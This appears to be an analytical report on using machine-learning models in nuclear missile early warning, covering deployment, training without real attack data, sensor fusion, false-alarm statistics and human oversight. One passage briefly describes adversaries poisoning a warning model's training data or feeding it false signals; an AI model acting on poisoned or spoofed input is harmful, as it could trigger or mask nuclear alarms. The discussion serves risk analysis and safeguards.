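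In peacetime, an operator at a theatre warning site must take two actions to send a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow a single action. The rule applies to reports, not weapons. The second action only prevents accidental reports and gives the operator no new evidence about whether the missile is real. Dropping it probably saves a second or two per report, which could matter when dozens of missiles are in the air, but it makes accidental reports more likely when people are most ready to believe them.

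The instruction also defines the two kinds of error. A "false report" describes an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release. A "mission failure" occurs when the operator does not report a missile event that met the criteria. Censors have removed the ten measures of performance. Hayes found no public figures on how many events crews now detect and dismiss each day.

### Deployment, plans and speculation

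In the United States, operators still interpret the output of semi-automated systems, according to Agahi (2026) in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In September 2025 the Space Operations Command accepted FORGE, new data-processing software for missile-warning satellites, which it says improves speed and accuracy. Software can improve both without using a learned model. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that nuclear operations have used automation based on hand-written rules for decades, but they considered learned models too immature to work without human control in such risky tasks.

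Several American projects would use learned models or other AI. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks. The software would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data and finds connections that analysts might miss. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) cites press reports that a similar project called Pathfinder was already under way at NORAD.

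It isn't clear how much of this has reached the warning crews. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, says that AI is "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning. Hayes has "no doubt" that AI applications already supplement the system but doesn't identify any. None of these sources establishes that a learned model now decides whether an American missile warning is real.

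The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* infers from contracts and commanders' statements that the military also wants AI to predict launches. Predicting a launch would be harder than recognising one, because there is no rocket flame to detect beforehand. A false alarm could lead to a strike on missiles that nobody was about to fire.

Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a December 2025 Pentagon assessment that China has built large radars and infrared satellites that could support a counterstrike before the first enemy warhead explodes. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have published studies on suppressing false alarms from infrared satellites and on using machine learning to combine data from several sensors. These studies don't show what the military has deployed.

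Hruby and Miller report that Russia's system automatically warns the leadership as soon as it records a launch. A duty operator reports through a separate channel and can argue for blocking the warning if it looks like an error. Hruby and Miller found no public details of how the system processes its data. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, which used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe Perimeter as semi-autonomous, and nothing in their description suggests that it learned from data.

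### The case for learned models

Missile warning data is growing faster than people can read it. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at the American satellite control station in Colorado, while hundreds may be fired in a day during a war such as the one between the United States and Iran. Hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at high speed, add to the problem because ground radars detect them late and their targets are hard to predict. Hruby and Miller describe proposals to track them with a network of anywhere from 24 to hundreds of satellites. People could hardly combine readings from so many satellites in time without software.

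A learned model could also use evidence that operators have no time to examine. Hruby and Miller suggest comparing the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches from the same place. Agahi adds that a model could look for patterns in the data that point to a faulty sensor. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that leaders would have more time if such a model resolved ambiguous cases sooner.

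The unusual alarms of the Cold War give mixed support to these hopes. In March 1980, Soviet missiles seemed for a few minutes to threaten North America, and better trajectory prediction might have resolved that alarm earlier. A simple hand-written rule that compared the warning messages with the sensor data would have been enough to catch the failed chip behind the June 1980 alarm. A model trained before 1983 might have had no examples of the sunlit clouds that set off the Soviet satellite alarm that year.

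In November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on live screens. A learned model that took its data directly from the satellites and radars would have detected no attack, but one that used the same data as the screens and had trained on simulated attacks might have classified it as an attack because it closely matched the training data.

### Training without an attack

Engineers can train a model on real launches, since countries test missiles and fire them in conventional wars. But they have no recordings of a nuclear attack, in which hundreds of missiles might rise at once while the attacker jams radars or disables satellites. They would have to simulate one from physical models and intelligence about enemy weapons. If the people who write the simulator misjudge how an enemy would attack, the model can learn their mistake, and testing the model on the same simulator won't reveal the problem.

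New weapons create a similar problem on a smaller scale. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prove It Before You Use It* that a model fitted too closely to Russian and Chinese missiles may misclassify a new North Korean one. Messmer thinks the difference between peacetime and crisis data is one of the main obstacles to using AI safely for nuclear decisions.

An enemy may also try to make the model give wrong results by altering its training data or feeding it false signals. Falcone and colleagues expect a major nuclear power to try to hide real missiles, so that its victim has less time to respond. They think a terrorist group or a smaller state is more likely to fake an attack in order to start a war between others. Peacetime tests may not reveal either kind of deception, because an attacker has good reason to hold it back until it is needed.

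Operators would have little opportunity to learn how much to trust such a model in a crisis. In peacetime the correct answer is always "no attack", so they would see the model get it right day after day. Falcone and colleagues warn that this would lead people to overestimate its accuracy. In the laboratory experiments on automated aids, by contrast, researchers knew the answer in every trial, so they could tell participants how often the aid was right. Engineers also could not correct the model's confidence scores for the base rate in a nuclear crisis, because no record exists for estimating how often an alarm would be real.

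### One verdict from two sensors

Combining sensors in one model can weaken the requirement for two kinds of evidence. Suppose a model adds the evidence from satellites and radars into a single sum, z, and converts it into a score as described earlier. The satellite data contribute 10. The radars should have detected the missiles by now but detect nothing, which subtracts 2. The total is 8, which the model converts into a 99.97% probability of attack. The same data would not satisfy a rule that both kinds of sensor must confirm an attack.

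If the satellite's contribution of 10 is justified, the combined score is the better guide, because it uses all the evidence and the two-sensor rule discards some. But a fault that the model's designers did not foresee can also produce a large contribution. In 1983 the Soviet satellite system gave a false warning with its highest level of confidence. The two-sensor rule limits the damage one faulty sensor can do, even when nobody has identified the fault.

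Richter and Tom raise this concern about China. They argue that a combined assessment can make it harder to trace a detection to separate sensors, and that operators under time pressure may rely on that assessment instead of waiting for independent confirmation. They conclude that China probably lacks a firm two-sensor rule, but acknowledge that this is hard to judge from public sources. Evidence that China kept a separate assessment for each kind of sensor, or used the combined one only as advice, would weaken their conclusion.

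They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about misses, unlike American military analysts. A country with a relatively small arsenal may reasonably fear losing its weapons to an attack it detected too late. Horowitz and colleagues argue more generally that the states least confident in their ability to retaliate have the most reason to accept risky automation.

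### How long a clean record must be

Suppose that a developer claims a model will produce no more than one serious false alarm in I years, on average. If false alarms arrive independently at that rate, the chance of seeing none in T years is

P(no false alarm) = exp(−T/I)

This falls to 5% when T is about three times I. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the model must therefore run for three times the claimed interval without a serious false alarm. If there is one, the record must be longer still:

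| Claimed interval between serious false alarms | Years needed with no false alarm | Years needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 5 |
| 10 years | 30 | 47 |
| 100 years | 300 | 474 |
| 1,000 years | 3,000 | 4,744 |

Even 30 years would be longer than most software stays unchanged. If engineers retrain the model every two years, each version's record can support a claim of, at best, one serious false alarm every eight months. Running ten copies on the same data doesn't help, because they will all make the same mistakes. Developers could test the model on old sensor recordings, but only those that weren't used in training and that come from sensors like the current ones.

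A peacetime record is also weak evidence of how often a system would raise false alarms in a crisis. If a 30-day crisis occurs once a decade, 30 years contain only 90 days of crisis. Even if the system raised no false alarms in those 90 days, it could still average one per 30-day crisis.

Claims about ordinary false alarms are much easier to test. American officers held 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979. If a model halved that number, a year's trial would show it clearly. Northrop Grumman's software could therefore prove useful against routine false tracks within months, but that wouldn't show how it responds to a new kind of false alarm.

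A record without alarms can't establish any limit on the miss rate. If no attack occurs, a model that would detect every attack can have the same record as one that would detect none. A developer could also obtain such a record by raising the alarm threshold, which would increase the miss rate without anyone noticing.

Real launches provide some evidence of a model's miss rate. If a model detected 3,000 test and wartime launches and missed none, its miss rate for launches of that kind would probably be below one in 1,000. At six or more missiles a shift, American satellites might detect that many in a year. But a single missile from a known test site is much easier to detect than an attack by an enemy trying to blind the sensors, so the result can't be applied to such an attack.

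### Where the saved time goes

Faster detection reduces errors only if somebody uses the extra time to check the alarm. The 2013 model by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler makes it possible to estimate the effect. In that model, officers need an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm, and have 3.25 minutes if it seems to be a missile from a nearby submarine. The table applies their formula to a learned model that detects the missile one minute sooner:

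| Use of the saved minute | Time to check | Average time to resolve | Alarms still open at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned model | 3.25 min | 3.5 min | 40% |
| Officers check for longer | 4.25 min | 3.5 min | 30% |
| Officers check for longer, but alarms are harder to explain | 4.25 min | 5 min | 43% |
| Forces respond a minute sooner | 3.25 min | 3.5 min | 40% |
| Planners also cut a minute of checking | 2.25 min | 3.5 min | 53% |

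The gain disappears if the model's alarms take an average of 4.6 minutes to resolve instead of 3.5. This could easily happen if officers have to work out why a network raised an alarm. An extra minute matters little for intercontinental missiles, because nearly all alarms would still be resolved within the about 20 minutes available to decide.

Halving the number of false alarms may also reduce the danger by much less than half. Suppose that half of all alarms are routine and take an average of one minute to resolve, while the other half take an average of six. Of 100 alarms, about 31 would still be open after 3.25 minutes. If the model removed all 50 routine alarms, about 29 would still be open. Officers would have less work, which is valuable in itself, but nearly all the dangerous cases would remain.

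Militaries have made different choices between speed and checking. After the false alarms of June 1980, the Strategic Air Command gave up some of its bombers' escape time so that its duty officer could compare sources of data first. After 1991, the US Army let Patriot batteries rely on automatic fire. In China, according to Richter and Tom, the director of a missile-force research office won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, warns that states may rush to automate and so shorten their decision times.

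Hruby and Miller also describe a possible use of faster analysis to warn leaders before a second kind of sensor confirms a launch, if satellites had already detected preparations at the launch site. This would give leaders as much time as possible to think, and the system could correct the warning later. But leaders would start deciding on weaker evidence, and a correction may not undo what they have already ordered. It would also move strategic warning closer to the theatre standard, which puts speed first.

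### What a person could check

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Higgins reports that the United States, Britain, France and China have all promised human control over the final decision to launch. These pledges rule out a machine that launches on its own but don't restrict using learned models to detect an attack. A person could therefore keep full control of the decision while depending entirely on a model to determine whether an attack is under way.

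As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, even Perimeter left the launch decision to an official in a bunker. The system transferred launch authority to him if its sensors detected a nuclear explosion and it had lost contact with the leadership. That arrangement might well satisfy a pledge of human control, although the official would have had little information besides the system's conclusion.

A recent incident outside missile warning illustrates the weakness. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a CNN report that the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the error. People made every decision, and it isn't known how they found the mistake or exactly what part the AI played in it.

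Missile warning would allow much less time. In a fictional scenario by Falcone and colleagues, a Space Force sergeant in 2028 has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning. He used to compare warnings with the raw sensor data, but a new learned model has made that data inaccessible to him. The time limit is plausible because Hruby and Miller allow about 15 minutes for a leader's decision on an intercontinental attack, and the officers' checks have to come before that.

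In two minutes, officers can check whether a second kind of sensor has detected anything, whether the sensors are working, and whether another command post has the same picture. Officers resolved the American alarms of 1979 and June 1980 largely with checks like these. But two minutes is too short to find out why a network gave a score of 99%, whether its training data included anything similar, or whether somebody had tampered with that data. A president who receives only a summary and a confidence figure could check even less. Human control is therefore much more useful when operators still see separate sensor readings than when they see only a combined verdict.

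In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, argued that people should supervise missile detection instead of approving each result, to take advantage of the machine's speed. Russia's separate channel for the operator's objections works somewhat like this. If the operator needs three and a half minutes to recognise an error, the leadership has an uncorrected warning for that long. Requiring approval first would prevent this, but it would delay a true warning by the same amount and allow the operator to block it.

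Higgins proposes several algorithms trained on different data, independent sources for people to check the results against, and a system that still works if the AI fails. Using several algorithms would help only if their errors differed, and training them all on the same simulator would make their errors similar.

Falcone and colleagues would change the deadline instead. They support "decide under attack", a policy proposed by the retired Admiral James Winnefeld. After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if no warheads arrived. Officers could then keep checking the warning without fear of answering too late. But the strike would go ahead if the president died or lost contact with the forces, so a false alarm followed by a communications failure could start a war. Falcone and colleagues reply that if the warning were false, other means of communication would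 still be working. In November 1961, however, the Strategic Air Command lost all its links to NORAD at once, without any attack.
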